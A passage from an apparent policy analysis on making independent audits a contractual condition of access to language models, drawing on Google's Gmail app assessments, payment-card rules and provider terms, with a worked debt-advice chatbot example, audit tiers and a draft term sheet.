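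| Intermediary, or a national security or law enforcement use | The service or proposed use | Before access or use | Not listed in the policies | General policy appeal; no separate route stated | Customer vetting, possibly with provider review |
| Exception to a prohibited use | The partner, use, safeguards and commitments | Before the use begins | Case by case | General policy appeal; no separate route stated | Customer vetting, possibly with provider review |
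| Organisation verification | The business, an individual's identity, or both | Before access to certain models or features | Official records and identity documents | Only where the process offers one | Customer vetting |
| App in ChatGPT | The app's quality and compliance | At submission or at any later time | The developer's submission and any tests OpenAI runs | Yes, against removal | Provider review |
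| Daybreak, including GPT-6 Cyber | The applicant, its purpose and its account security; Persona checks businesses | Before access, with monitoring afterwards | Business or identity checks, described work and technical settings | Support handles access problems; no formal appeal stated | Customer vetting, then provider review |
| Daybreak partner product | The product's workflow and safeguards | Before launch | Joint building and validation | None stated | Provider review |

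How much providers check developers depends largely on the capability and who gets access to it. A security team using GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems faces several checks, while a company offering debt advice to thousands of vulnerable people may face none before launch. This approach makes sense if the main aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, but it does much less to protect people from a well-meaning developer whose product works badly.

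The partner programme would need the smallest change to become an audit condition. OpenAI's engineers could still help partners build their products, but an independent auditor would do the final validation, and OpenAI would withhold production access until it had the auditor's report. The auditor would also need to examine how the product affects its users, since a security tool can comply with every limit on the model and still give customers false confidence.

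## Deciding which applications must be audited

A provider with thousands of developers can have all their applications audited lightly or a few of them audited thoroughly. Mökander and colleagues recommend selective audits, but elsewhere in the same paper they write as if every application should be audited continuously. They don't explain why they prefer selective audits, but the reason may be their general aim of designing procedures that are practical and worth their cost.

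In a hypothetical case where 10,000 applications each need a $20,000 audit, the total cost is $200 million. A budget of $10 million would pay for 500 such audits, or for $1,000 of work on every application. For $1,000, an auditor could read the developer's documents and perhaps run an automated test, but could hardly find out what happened to the people who followed a chatbot's advice.

There is still a good case for auditing every application. A provider can't know which applications are dangerous until someone examines them, and OpenAI's reviewers failed to predict much of the misuse they later found. Choosing which applications to audit also relies on what developers say about their products, and a developer who has overlooked a risk won't declare it. If every application needed an audit, developers couldn't avoid one by staying small or disguising a product's purpose.

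A provider can get some of these benefits by choosing most audits according to risk and also auditing a small random sample of the remaining applications. The sample would show how often applications judged low-risk have serious faults, and no developer could be sure of avoiding an audit.

### Google's assessment of apps that read Gmail

Google has run a selective scheme since 2019 that works much like an audit condition, although it controls access to people's data rather than to a model. A developer whose app asks for "restricted" permissions, such as reading someone's Gmail messages, may have to get an outside firm to assess its security. Wen (2018) announced the policy in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*. The assessments would include simulated attacks, checks that users could delete their accounts, and reviews of the developer's plans for handling security incidents.

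Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an audit for apps that can access restricted data from or through a server. Google exempts some apps, including those still in testing, those used only within one organisation, and personal apps with fewer than 100 users.

The assessments can find serious faults. GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*, a diary by the developer of a mailing tool for Gmail, records that assessors found a critical flaw on the first day of testing in 2019. Flaws of this kind can let an attacker run commands on a database. The developer had already made substantial security improvements to prepare, and he fixed the flaw that evening. The assessors told him that they had done "tens" of assessments and that no company had yet failed. As with OpenAI's approval rate, we can infer little from this about the value of the checks.

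#### The effect on small developers

The assessments at first cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more a year, according to The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019), and developers had only two approved firms to choose from. James Ivings, whose small company made an app for unsubscribing from mailing lists, said it would probably have to shut down. The founder of another email app asked Google to vary its requirements with how many users an app had. GMass named two small products, Context.io and EmailMonkey, whose makers had announced plans to close.

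Google later adopted tiers of assessment under a framework run by an industry group, the App Defense Alliance (Google, 2022). Low-risk apps needed only a self-assessment or an automated scan. An authorised lab might assess an app that had many users, handled very sensitive data or had suffered a recent breach.

Even a low fixed fee can be too much for an app that earns little or nothing. In 2024 Google stopped offering a free self-scan to developers who needed restricted permissions. When D'Mello (2024), in *Casa verification*, asked other developers what the assessment would now cost, one found a price of $540 a year. That was less than 4% of the lowest price in 2019, but D'Mello later retired some apps because paying about $500 every year was no longer feasible. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small apps and considered charging users to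 recover the money.

#### How the tiers work now

According to Google's *Security Assessment*, each app now gets one of two assurance levels, AL1 or AL2, based on its number of users, the permissions it requests and other signals. App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* sets the same security requirements for both levels, and only the method of assessment differs. At AL2, a lab tests the app and the systems it runs on. At AL1, according to Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*, the developer supplies evidence and a lab verifies it.

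Leviathan Security, the firm that assessed GMass, has listed AL1 assessments at $3,000 to $6,000, depending on how soon the developer wants to start. On another page, the firm says it offers only AL2 because it thinks AL1 gives too little assurance, though it has an interest in recommending the more thorough test because it sells it.

Google decides which level an app needs, so a developer can't choose the easier one. An app that has passed at AL2 must stay at that level. Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a comprehensive test every year, whether or not the app has changed.

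If a model provider required more audits than assessors could carry out, sound applications would have to wait to launch. The supply of assessors has grown but remains small. In 2019, the developer of GMass asked his assessors to examine a second app, but they were too busy. In October 2025, the App Defense Alliance's *CASA Authorized Assessors* listed nine firms, and the Alliance had paused admitting new ones while it moved to the Linux Foundation.

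These assessments cover security, which is only part of an application audit. The App Defense Alliance cut its requirements from 134 to 73 in *Update 03-29-2023* (2023). It removed many because they duplicated others, and one because it called for a legal and compliance review, which the Alliance ruled out of scope. It also removed some checks for malicious code because assessors could not complete them in a reasonable time. A debt-advice chatbot could pass such an assessment and still recommend a payday loan to every client. Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* mentions an assessment for AI applications under development, but that assessment also concerns security.

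### Triggers, and how developers could avoid them

Developers sometimes change a product to avoid Google's assessment. This can be a good thing, because an app without access to people's messages can't leak them. When Temple asked about the cost of the assessment, another developer suggested looking for narrower permissions that would not require one.

Other ways around the rules leave the risk unchanged. Cyberduck's *Setup a Custom OAuth Client ID for Google Drive & Google Cloud Storage* explains how people whose file-transfer program Google has blocked can each register a separate client ID, the identifier by which Google recognises an app, and connect through that. In *A workaround for connecting Mountain Duck to Google Drive accounts*, jerapiblaze attributes the block to the developers' failure to get their assessment in time. The program can still reach the same files, but Google now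 sees many small apps instead of one large one.

A provider should therefore prefer triggers that a developer can avoid only by making the product safer, though none of the triggers below fully meets that test.

**Field of use.** A wrong answer about debt, law or health can do lasting damage, and auditors in these fields can check applications against professional rules. Some products, such as medical devices, already undergo tests before sale, and Mökander and colleagues suggest making the application audit part of those tests. The debt-advice company could avoid this trigger by calling its chatbot a "budgeting companion", even if it still told clients which debts to pay first. The provider should therefore define the field by what the application tells people and check a sample of conversations.

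OpenAI tested for open-endedness in its earlier reviews, and this test is still useful for general writing tools. A developer could appear to limit an application's topic by instructing the model to discuss only debt, even if a persistent user could get it to discuss other subjects. A reviewer should therefore try to get the model off topic before accepting the limit.

A sensible threshold is to require an audit if an application can use tools to take actions that are hard to reverse and that no person has approved. A client can correct a chatbot's draft letter to a creditor before sending it, but if the chatbot can agree a repayment plan and set up the payments, the client may discover a mistake only when there is no money left for rent. A developer could get around this threshold by adding a confirmation button that everyone presses without reading, or by passing the chatbot's output to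 separate software that makes the payment. To prevent the second workaround, the provider should treat everything that follows automatically from the output as part of the application.

**Restricted capabilities.** Requiring an audit before unlocking a capability, such as writing exploits, is the easiest trigger to apply because the provider knows which customers have that capability. But a developer might get a similar result by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces for an ordinary model, or by switching to an open-weight model. This trigger would also not cover the debt-advice chatbot.

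**Number and vulnerability of end users.** A fault in a popular application can hurt more people, but developers can manipulate their user counts. The GMass developer kept another of his apps under Google's 100-user limit and planned to keep it there by cutting off inactive users. After he complained about how Google counted users, Google raised his limit to 200. By 2024, Google was telling developers that the limit applied over a project's whole lifetime and that they could not reset it.

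Firms respond to much larger thresholds in the same way. A Spanish tax unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms clustered just below that line. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a firm at the margin cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5% to stay there. *Size Management in Response to Mandatory Audit Rules* (Aase, 2022) found that Norwegian firms also adjusted their size to avoid compulsory financial audits, though the total revenue lost was immaterial. This suggests that a threshold can distort some firms' behaviour without doing much economic damage. A provider would still miss the applications that stayed just below its threshold.

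An application's developer could divide customers among several accounts, or ask each end user to open an account with the provider and connect it to the application. The provider could look for identical instructions arriving from many accounts and count them as one product. Vulnerable users are harder to count, and the provider should consider who is likely to use the application, whatever its terms say. The debt-advice company, for example, might state in its terms that people in crisis should not use the chatbot, then advertise it to people who have missed their rent.

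An audit goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, rewrites its instructions, adds a tool or starts serving a different group of people. Google may require a new assessment when an app adds a restricted permission. A developer could avoid a similar rule by making many small changes, none of which would require a new audit on its own. The provider should therefore compare the current application with the last audited version and set an expiry date for the audit. Google's compulsory yearly test catches gradual change, but it makes the developer of a stable app pay for much the same test again.

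### When an audit is worth its cost

A trigger shows that an application may be risky, but the provider also needs to decide whether the risk justifies an audit. One possible rule is to audit when

p·d·r·L > C + (1 − p)·f·V

The left side is the harm that the audit can be expected to prevent, and the right side is its expected cost. The terms are:

- p is the chance that the application has a serious fault.
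- d is the chance that the audit finds the fault if there is one.
- r is the share of the harm that remediation removes once the auditor has found the fault.
- L is the loss the fault would cause without an audit, before anyone else noticed and corrected it.
- C is the cost of the audit, including the developer's own time.
- f is the chance that the audit wrongly holds back a sound application.
- V is the cost of holding it back, including the help that its users have to do without.

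The factor (1 − p), the chance that the application has no serious fault, appears because only such an application can be held back by mistake.

In an invented example, p = 2%, d = 0.7, r = 0.8, C = $20,000, f = 5% and V = $200,000. If a serious fault would cause a loss of $5 million, the audit's expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $56,000. Its expected cost is $20,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $29,800, so the provider should require the audit. If the loss would be only $1 million, the expected benefit falls to $11,200, which is less than the cost. The benefit equals the cost at a loss of about $2.66 million.

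Suppose a serious fault in the debt-advice chatbot would mislead one client in twenty and cost each misled client $2,000. The average loss would be $100 per client, so the audit becomes worthwhile at about 27,000 clients.

A small error in the inputs can change the result. If p is 1% instead of 2%, the audit is no longer worthwhile even for a $5 million loss, because it prevents $28,000 of harm at a cost of $29,900. Even if the audit cost only $540, the price quoted for Google's assessment in 2024, the expected cost would be $10,340, nearly all of it from wrongly holding back sound applications. The audit would then be barely worthwhile for a $1 million loss, where the benefit is $11,200, but only if it finds as many faults as the expensive one. If it finds 30% of them instead of 70%, the benefit drops to $4,800.

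The fault rate, p, and the loss, L, are the hardest figures to estimate. If 2% of applications have faults and audits find 70% of them, auditing a random sample of 100 applications would find one or two, too few for a precise estimate of p. The loss is hard to measure because harm may appear long after the conversation, and some of it, such as distress, has no obvious price.

The other figures are a little easier to estimate. Planting faults in a trial application can test an auditor's skill, and a second auditor can re-examine some of the refusals. Auditors' quotes cover only part of C. Aase found signs that management time also mattered to firms avoiding financial audits, and GMass expected to spend more on the development work needed to pass Google's assessment than on the fee.

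The rule leaves out faults that developers correct before the audit, as the GMass developer did, so it may understate the benefit. It also gives the client's $2,000 loss the same weight as $2,000 spent by the company that pays for the audit. A provider could not estimate every term for every application, but it could make rough estimates for whole classes of applications and use them to set its thresholds.

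### Three tiers

A provider could combine the triggers in a scheme with three tiers.

| Tier | Typical applications | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Narrow tools outside sensitive fields that cannot act on their own | Describe the purpose, users, tools and safeguards, and accept a small chance of a random audit |
| Provider review | Open-ended products, tools whose actions people can reverse, restricted capabilities for internal use, and small supervised pilots in sensitive fields | Let the provider's staff test the application before launch |
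| Independent audit | Tailored advice to the public in sensitive fields, irreversible actions without human approval, and restricted capabilities offered to outsiders | Undergo an independent audit before launch, after a material change and at a fixed renewal date |

The provider would assign each application's tier, as Google does, and the tier would depend on the application's most serious trigger. Developers would have to report changes that might move their application to a higher tier. Unlike Google, the provider should let an application move down if the developer removes the risky feature, because otherwise the developer has less reason to remove it. Only the third tier guarantees an independent examination, so the provider should not describe applications in the first two tiers as audited unless they were in the random sample.

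The debt-advice chatbot belongs in the third tier. It gives tailored advice in a regulated field to people who may be desperate, and no adviser sees most of its answers. The company could first run a pilot in the second tier with a few hundred clients if an adviser approved every answer before the client saw it. If the company published only its budget calculator, without any advice from the model about which debts to pay, self-declaration would be enough.

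An audit may be worthwhile even for a small company that will never have 27,000 clients. That figure assumes a 2% chance of a serious fault, which may be optimistic for a new product in a difficult field. At 10%, with the other invented figures unchanged, the audit would be worthwhile from about 5,200 clients.

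## Writing the audit terms into the contract

Once a provider has put the debt-advice chatbot in the third tier, the provider's contract must require the company to get the audit. A clause such as "the developer shall undergo regular independent audits" does not specify who picks the auditor, who sees the report or whether a company that refuses loses access. The most useful published model comes from social media, where Meta reserves the right to audit apps that use data from its products.

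### Four ways to require an audit

| Device | Possible wording | If the developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Condition before access | "Production access begins when the provider receives the auditor's report." | Access never begins, but the developer has broken no promise and owes no damages |
| Continuing promise | "The developer will have the application audited every 12 months." | Missing an audit is a breach. The provider can claim damages, and can suspend or end access if the contract allows it |
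| Right to audit on demand | "The provider may appoint an independent auditor on 10 days' notice." | Nothing is due until the provider asks. Refusing is then a breach |
| Warranty | "The developer warrants that an independent auditor has examined the application." | If the statement is false, the developer is in breach from the day it makes it, even if it made an honest mistake |

Each way of writing the audit requirement into the contract has a gap. If an audit is only a condition of gaining access, the debt-advice company could meet it and then replace the chatbot's model a month later without breaking any term. A continuing promise covers later audits, but if the company breaks it, access continues until the provider acts. A provider with a right to audit on demand might never use it. A warranty that the chatbot has been audited is the weakest, because the company could give it truthfully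 even if the audit found the chatbot dangerous.

Damages are a poor remedy for a missed audit. The provider would struggle to prove its losses, and its own terms may cap what it can recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap either party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for certain claims by third parties. If Anthropic added an audit promise to those terms and the debt-advice company had paid $6,000 in fees over that period, the company would risk at most $6,000 in damages for the breach itself by skipping a $20,000 audit. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had a similar cap but lifted it for wilful misconduct, which might include a deliberate refusal to be audited.

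The provider should therefore rely mainly on its control of access. It can make the first audit a condition of launch, have the developer promise regular audits, and state that access depends on keeping that promise. A right to audit on demand is useful after a serious complaint. A warranty that the developer gave the auditor complete and accurate information can support these terms.

The drafter should spell out what happens if a term is not met instead of relying on the words "condition" and "warranty". In English law, a condition can also mean a promise so important that any breach lets the other party end the contract, while breach of a warranty normally gives a right only to damages. American lawyers often use "warranty" to mean an assurance that a fact is true, so the difference matters to a provider that sells in many countries. Anthropic, for example, applies Irish law to its British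 and European customers and Californian law to everyone else.

### What existing terms offer a drafter

Meta reserves the right to audit how developers handle data obtained through its platform, using its own staff or outside professionals working at its direction. It may normally audit a developer once per calendar year, but more often for reasons such as a suspected violation or a change in the developer's ownership. The developer must give auditors access to its systems and records and make knowledgeable staff available for questions. Because even outside auditors act for Meta, these audits lack the independence of an application audit.

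Anthropic asks for much less. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify how they use its services. Anthropic could presumably ask the debt-advice company for an existing audit report, but this duty to supply information would be hard to read as requiring the company to hire an auditor.

The audit clause in OpenAI's 2025 services agreement covered OpenAI's own security rather than the customer's application. Once a year, a customer could ask for a copy of the latest report by an independent auditor. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version dated January 2026, so anyone borrowing the 2025 wording should compare the two.

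Other terms make the developer responsible without requiring anyone to examine its product. Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes a developer responsible for what end users do through its account and what they submit to the model. The developer must also cover Stability AI's losses from claims over products built on Stability AI's services. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids advice on "essential services" unless a qualified professional reviews it and the AI's role and limits are disclosed. The policy leaves unclear whether debt advice counts as an essential service. If it does, the chatbot would break this rule whenever it gave advice that an adviser hadn't reviewed.

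Making the developer pay for harm gives it a reason to be careful. But a small company may not know that its chatbot has a fault, and it may not have the money to compensate everyone the fault hurts. An audit gives the company a chance to find the fault before anyone is hurt.

### The terms clause by clause

#### Scope and standard

The scope clause sets which parts of the product the auditor may examine. An audit confined to the developer's use of the API costs less and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets, but the auditor might never see the budget calculator or learn whether an adviser answers when the chatbot hands over a distressed client. Meta defines an app broadly, to include its code, tools and website, but defines an audit as a review of the systems and records that process Meta's data. A model provider that copied this definition of an audit would learn how the chatbot stores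 data but nothing about the advice it gives. A clause covering "all the developer's systems" would be too broad, because it would let the auditor search the company's payroll.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the application by. Fixed criteria make audits comparable and let the developer prepare, while an open question about possible harm lets the auditor look for faults nobody listed. For a risky application, the contract should include both, but should say which findings can lead to the developer losing access. If the contract relies on a phrase such as "industry standards", as Meta does for data security, the parties are likely to argue after the audit about what the developer should have done.

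Standards also change. According to Meta's *Data Protection Assessment Content*, the company continually updates its data protection questions, and developers may face different ones depending on when they received the assessment. Updates are sensible because new risks appear, but if the contract refers to criteria "as amended from time to time", a developer could prepare for one test and face another. The contract can avoid this by specifying the version in force on the day the auditor starts work.

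#### Choice of auditor and payment

If the provider appoints the auditor, the developer can't choose a lenient one, but the auditor may be reluctant to blame the provider's model. An auditor appointed by the developer has a reason to please the developer. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer choose from a list the provider has approved. The contract should exclude anyone who has a financial stake in either company or has recently worked on the application, and should forbid a fee that depends on the result. If the contract requires only "a qualified third party", the debt-advice company could hire the consultant who designed its safeguards.

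Meta pays for an audit that finds nothing wrong. If the audit reveals "any non-compliance", the developer must reimburse the reasonable costs of that audit and any follow-up. This spares careful developers the expense and gives the others an incentive to improve. But an out-of-date record would make a developer liable for these costs just as a serious leak would, and Meta saves money whenever its auditors find a fault. A better clause would charge developers only for serious faults, up to a limit.

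The contract could require the developer to pay for every audit, as Google's scheme does for apps that read Gmail. The provider then has no reason to avoid ordering audits that do little good. If the provider pays for every audit, small developers can afford to take part, but the provider may order shallow audits to save money. Whoever pays, the contract should prevent the payer from withholding the fee because it dislikes the findings.

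#### Timing and access to evidence

The debt-advice company needs an audit before launch, to protect its first users, and a later one that can examine real conversations. Its contract should also cover late audits. If the company booked in good time but misses the deadline because every approved firm is busy, it should keep whatever access it already has.

"Once a year" leaves the interval between audits unclear. A developer could face audits in December and again in January under a limit of one per calendar year, like Meta's. If the contract instead requires one audit in each calendar year, the first could be in January 2027 and the second in December 2028, almost two years later. The deadline for each audit should run from the date of the last report.

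Meta gives at least 10 business days' written notice of an audit, unless it decides that it needs access sooner. Notice lets the developer gather records and keep the right staff available. It also gives a dishonest developer time to hide violations, so the provider should be able to shorten the notice period when it has evidence of serious harm.

During the audit, the auditor will want conversation logs, a test copy of the chatbot and interviews with the advisers who take over from it. Full logs show how the chatbot treats real people, but they contain details of clients' debts and health. A sample with names removed is usually a fair compromise, as long as the auditor selects it. The contract also has to set how long the developer keeps its logs, within the limits of data protection law, because a right to see "all records" achieves little if the developer may delete them after a week.

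Other companies hold some of the evidence. Meta requires developers to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to get their suppliers to cooperate with an audit. The debt-advice company could ask the firm that hosts its logs, be refused and still have complied. If a supplier's evidence is essential, the company should secure the auditor's access before it signs the supplier's contract. The model provider must also give the auditor written permission to try to break the chatbot's safeguards.

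#### Confidentiality and the report

Developers have good reason to worry about who sees their instructions and code. Meta expressly keeps the right to develop products that compete with its developers' apps, and a model provider might likewise launch its own debt-advice service. The contract should therefore let the provider use what it learns from an audit only to run the audit and enforce the result.

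A confidentiality clause can also be too strict. Anthropic lets confidential information be shared only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, unless the law requires disclosure. Such a clause could stop an auditor from warning a housing charity that uses the same chatbot. An exception for urgent risks to people would solve this if the contract says whom the auditor may warn.

The contract must also specify who receives the report. A developer would often prefer to send the provider a summary, which protects the developer's secrets and encourages frankness with the auditor. But the provider can't decide whether to cut off access without seeing the evidence for serious findings, and if only the developer receives the report, it can pass on only the flattering parts. It is simplest for the auditor to send the same report to both on the same day, leaving out clients' names and any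 code the findings don't depend on. End users need much less, perhaps a public notice of the audit's date, what it covered and any serious fault that remains.

#### Remediation and re-audit

Meta requires developers to correct faults "as soon as reasonably practicable", and Meta decides what that means. A flexible deadline can suit both a small fix and a redesign, but the developer can't plan around it. Fixed deadlines are clearer, and should be shorter for more dangerous faults. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both give a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before termination. That might be reasonable for missing records, but it would be far too long for a chatbot that ignores threats of suicide. In that case, the provider would have to rely on its separate right to suspend access.

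If the contract requires a developer to "address" a finding, the developer can comply by writing a plan. Requiring it to "correct" the fault, and the auditor to confirm the correction, gives the provider something it can check.

An application will change after its audit. Meta requires a new review if a developer changes an app's core functions or data handling in a way that would make the app seem unfamiliar or different to users. This rule covers a budget calculator that becomes a loan broker. It might not cover a new model behind the same chat window, because clients wouldn't notice the change even if the advice got worse. A contract for language model access should therefore list the changes that make an audit out of date, including the removal of a human check. It should also let the auditor retest only the affected parts, or developers will put off useful updates to avoid a full audit.

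Sometimes the provider causes the change. Stability AI can retire or upgrade some services without notice. If a provider with a similar power also required an audit for every new model, it could force the debt-advice company to buy an audit on short notice. A fair contract would give the company several months to move to the new model, or make the provider pay for the retest.

#### Suspension, termination and appeal

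Suspension protects users while the parties find out what went wrong. Meta may suspend an app with or without notice, even during an investigation, if it believes the developer may have broken its terms or has answered an audit request late. Anthropic may suspend access when it reasonably believes a customer or its users are breaking certain terms, but it promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promised to make reasonable efforts to keep any suspension in a security emergency as narrow as possible.

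A broad power to suspend access quickly is safer if the chatbot is giving dangerous advice, but it is also easier to misuse, and cutting off the whole chatbot could strand clients in the middle of a case. The contract should let the provider switch off the faulty function first if possible, and require the company to keep a phone line to human advisers open. It should also explicitly list a missed audit as a ground for suspension. Otherwise the developer could argue that failing to commission an audit is not "using" the service in breach of the terms.

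Providers should normally reserve termination for developers that refuse to be audited or fail to correct a serious fault. But Anthropic can already end its contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. If it adopted an audit condition, a developer could pay $20,000 for an audit, pass it and lose access a month later. A developer with enough bargaining power might ask the provider to agree not to terminate without cause before the next audit is due. The provider would lose some freedom to drop unprofitable customers, but developers would have more reason to pay for the audit.

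The developer can also end the contract, perhaps just before a bad audit report. Meta keeps its audit rights until a year after the developer has shown that it has stopped using the data and that neither it nor its suppliers still have copies. A model provider has less reason to examine an application that no longer uses its model, but people may already have acted on the application's bad advice. The duties to finish an audit already under way and to warn affected clients should therefore continue after the contract ends.

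The ordinary dispute procedure may be too slow for an appeal. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal negotiation before arbitration, which for a British customer takes place in Dublin. The debt-advice company might run out of money by then. A second approved auditor could re-examine the disputed finding within ten days, at the expense of whoever is wrong. The provider's staff could decide faster, but they would be judging their own employer's decision. The clause must also specify whether access continues during the appeal. A sensible rule is to keep access suspended only if the auditor found an immediate danger to people.

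### Reaching developers through intermediaries

A provider can't simply enforce its terms against a developer who has signed only with a cloud platform, but it can make the developer accept those terms directly. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* describes Anthropic as the seller of its models on the platform. Customers who use them agree to Anthropic's terms, including a duty to answer requests for information, so an audit condition in those terms would bind them too. Anthropic also contracts directly with US government customers who order through the reseller Carahsoft.

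The arrangement on Bedrock differs for Alibaba's Qwen models, which AWS sells itself under additional terms that include each model's licence. When the intermediary is the seller, the provider usually needs a flow-down term, which requires the intermediary to impose the same obligations on its own customers. OpenAI has a simple one for a feature that creates synthetic voices from text. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, keep OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and require their end users to do the same.

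Before a developer uses a supplier in connection with Meta's platform, the supplier must agree in writing to use the data only on the developer's behalf and to impose the same requirements on its own suppliers. Meta can ask for a list of these suppliers and for proof of the agreements. The agreement need not be elaborate, since Meta's guidance on one of its compliance questions lists standard terms of service as an example.

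For an audit condition, the flow-down term should oblige the intermediary to:

- put the audit duty into its contract with each developer, and require any further reseller to do the same;
- tell the provider which developers are using the model for applications that need an audit;
- have the auditor send the report to the provider directly;
- suspend a developer when the provider asks it to on grounds set out in the contract.

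If the contract only requires a reseller to "pass on applicable policies", the reseller could post a link to them on its website and never ask the developer for an audit report. The provider could then complain to the reseller but might have no claim against the developer. The reseller's contract with the developer can name the provider as entitled to enforce the audit duty, although whether a court would agree depends on the governing law.

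Intermediaries will object to handing over a list of their customers, because the provider could use it to sell to those customers directly. They could instead give the list to an independent registry that tells the provider only whether each application has a valid audit. The provider would still need a way to identify any application it had to suspend.

Another option is to limit the number of intermediaries between the provider and end users. Stability AI lets developers offer its services to end users only as part of their own product, unless it approves another arrangement in writing. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries serves a similar purpose. Both rules depend on the provider controlling access to its models. Stability AI also applies its acceptable use policy to people who run its models on their own machines, but the penalty it names is losing access to its products and services,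 which may not deter someone who already has a copy.

### How card networks make shops prove their security

The payment-card industry has used flow-down terms for security assessments for about two decades. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The major card networks set up a council in 2006 to maintain the standard, but they impose it through their own contracts.

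Suppose a furniture shop accepts Visa cards. It has a contract with a bank, called the acquirer, that processes its card payments, and the acquirer has a contract with Visa. Visa's rules require the acquirer to ensure that its merchants comply with the standard. The acquirer therefore requires compliance in its contract with the shop, and the shop sends it proof. The amount of proof depends mainly on the number of transactions. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a detailed annual assessment, by an outside assessor or in some cases its own staff. A small shop usually fills in a self-assessment questionnaire.

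Penalties also pass from the card network to the acquirer and then to the merchant. After thieves stole card data from the American retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers more than $13 million, and they recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco disputed the charges and sued Visa. Acquirers take the rules seriously because they must pay first and then collect from the merchant.

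Many businesses do not stay compliant with the PCI standard for payment card security. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it studied were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016. The share fell to 27.9% in 2019 and recovered to 43.4% in 2020. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because an organisation that missed one requirement counted as non-compliant. The sample was also not random, and the figures are weak evidence about small shops that assess themselves.

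A business can also pass an assessment and suffer a breach soon afterwards. The American retailer Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had stolen data from about 40 million payment cards. Either the assessment missed something or Target's security slipped afterwards, and an annual certificate would not protect customers in either case.

A model provider could copy the chain by charging a cloud platform for each high-risk application it serves without a valid audit, which would give the platform a financial reason to check. But the threat of losing access would often be weaker than it is for card payments, because a developer can often switch to another model, while a shop that loses its acquirer may find it hard to take cards at all. A large cloud platform might also refuse such a term, especially if the provider depends on it for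 computing power. The provider would also have to write much more of the standard itself, because PCI assessors work from a detailed list of security requirements and nobody has an equally settled list for good debt advice.

### A term sheet for the debt-advice chatbot

The terms below assume that the company deals directly with the provider. The figures are examples, and a lawyer would need to turn the terms into a contract.

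| Subject | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Access | The company may run a pilot with up to 300 clients if an adviser approves every answer. Public access begins when an auditor reports that no serious fault remains. It continues only while the company keeps to these terms. |
| Scope | The audit covers the model version, instructions, budget calculator, information pages, safeguards and handover to advisers. It does not cover the company's other business. |
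| Standard | The auditor applies the provider's published criteria for debt advice, in the version in force when work starts, and looks for other ways the chatbot could seriously harm clients. |
| Auditor | The company chooses from the provider's approved list. The auditor has no stake in either company and has not worked on the chatbot's design. |
| Payment | The company pays up to $20,000 for each regular audit, and the provider pays the rest. The provider pays for any extra audit it orders, unless the auditor finds a serious fault. |
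| Timing | After the first audit, the next report is due within 12 months of the last. The provider may order an extra audit on 10 business days' notice, or sooner if it has evidence of serious harm. |
| Evidence | The company keeps conversation logs for 90 days. The auditor draws a sample with names removed, tests a copy of the chatbot and interviews staff. The provider permits these tests. |
| Confidentiality | The provider uses what it learns only for the audit and enforcement. The auditor may warn the provider, the regulator or affected organisations about an urgent danger. |
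| Report | The auditor sends the same report to the company and the provider on the same day. The company publishes the date, scope and any serious fault it has not corrected. |
| Remediation | The company switches off a dangerous function within 24 hours. It corrects other serious faults within 30 days and minor ones within 90. The auditor confirms each serious correction. |
| Changes | The company gets a retest of the affected parts before it changes the model, lets the chatbot take new actions, serves a new group of clients or removes a human check. If the provider retires the model, it gives six months' notice and pays for the retest. |
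| Suspension | The provider may suspend public access for a missed audit, a late correction or an immediate danger. It gives reasons and, where it can, suspends only the faulty function. The company keeps its advisers' phone line open. |
| Termination | The provider may end access if the company refuses an audit or leaves a serious fault uncorrected 30 days after a final warning. The company must still finish any audit under way and warn clients whom a fault has affected. |
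| Appeal | A second approved auditor decides disputed findings within 10 days. Access continues in the meantime unless the first auditor found an immediate danger. The losing side pays. |

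## Choosing an auditor and carrying out the audit

The term sheet lets the debt-advice company choose its auditor from the provider's approved list. The provider still has to decide who belongs on that list. It should also reconsider whether the company should choose, because a large experiment with environmental auditors in India suggests that an approved list does little to keep auditors honest.

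### Who could do the audit

Mökander and colleagues illustrate each of their five arrangements with an example from another field. Private firms could audit language model applications as accounting firms audit company finances. A government agency could audit them in the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. An industry body could be funded by its members' fees, like the British Safety Council, and a non-profit could be funded by grants and donations, like the Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry. The fifth arrangement is an international organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

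They discuss the strengths and weaknesses of only two types of auditor, private firms and a government agency. The table applies their points to an audit required by a model provider and adds the likely trade-offs for the other three types.

| Who audits | Independence | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it, because the firm wants to be rehired | Fast, as long as there are enough firms | Competition makes firms keep up with the technology |
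| Government agency | Strong towards both developer and provider | Slow, with long lead times that could hold up new products | Uniform methods, but the agency may struggle to recruit good testers |
| Industry body | Strong towards the developer, but its members are providers, so it may hesitate to blame a member's model | Slow to set up, then fairly fast | Members can share what they know about their models |
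| Non-profit | Takes no fee from the developer, but may depend on a few donors | Limited by its grants | A debt charity would know the clients well but might not know how to test software |
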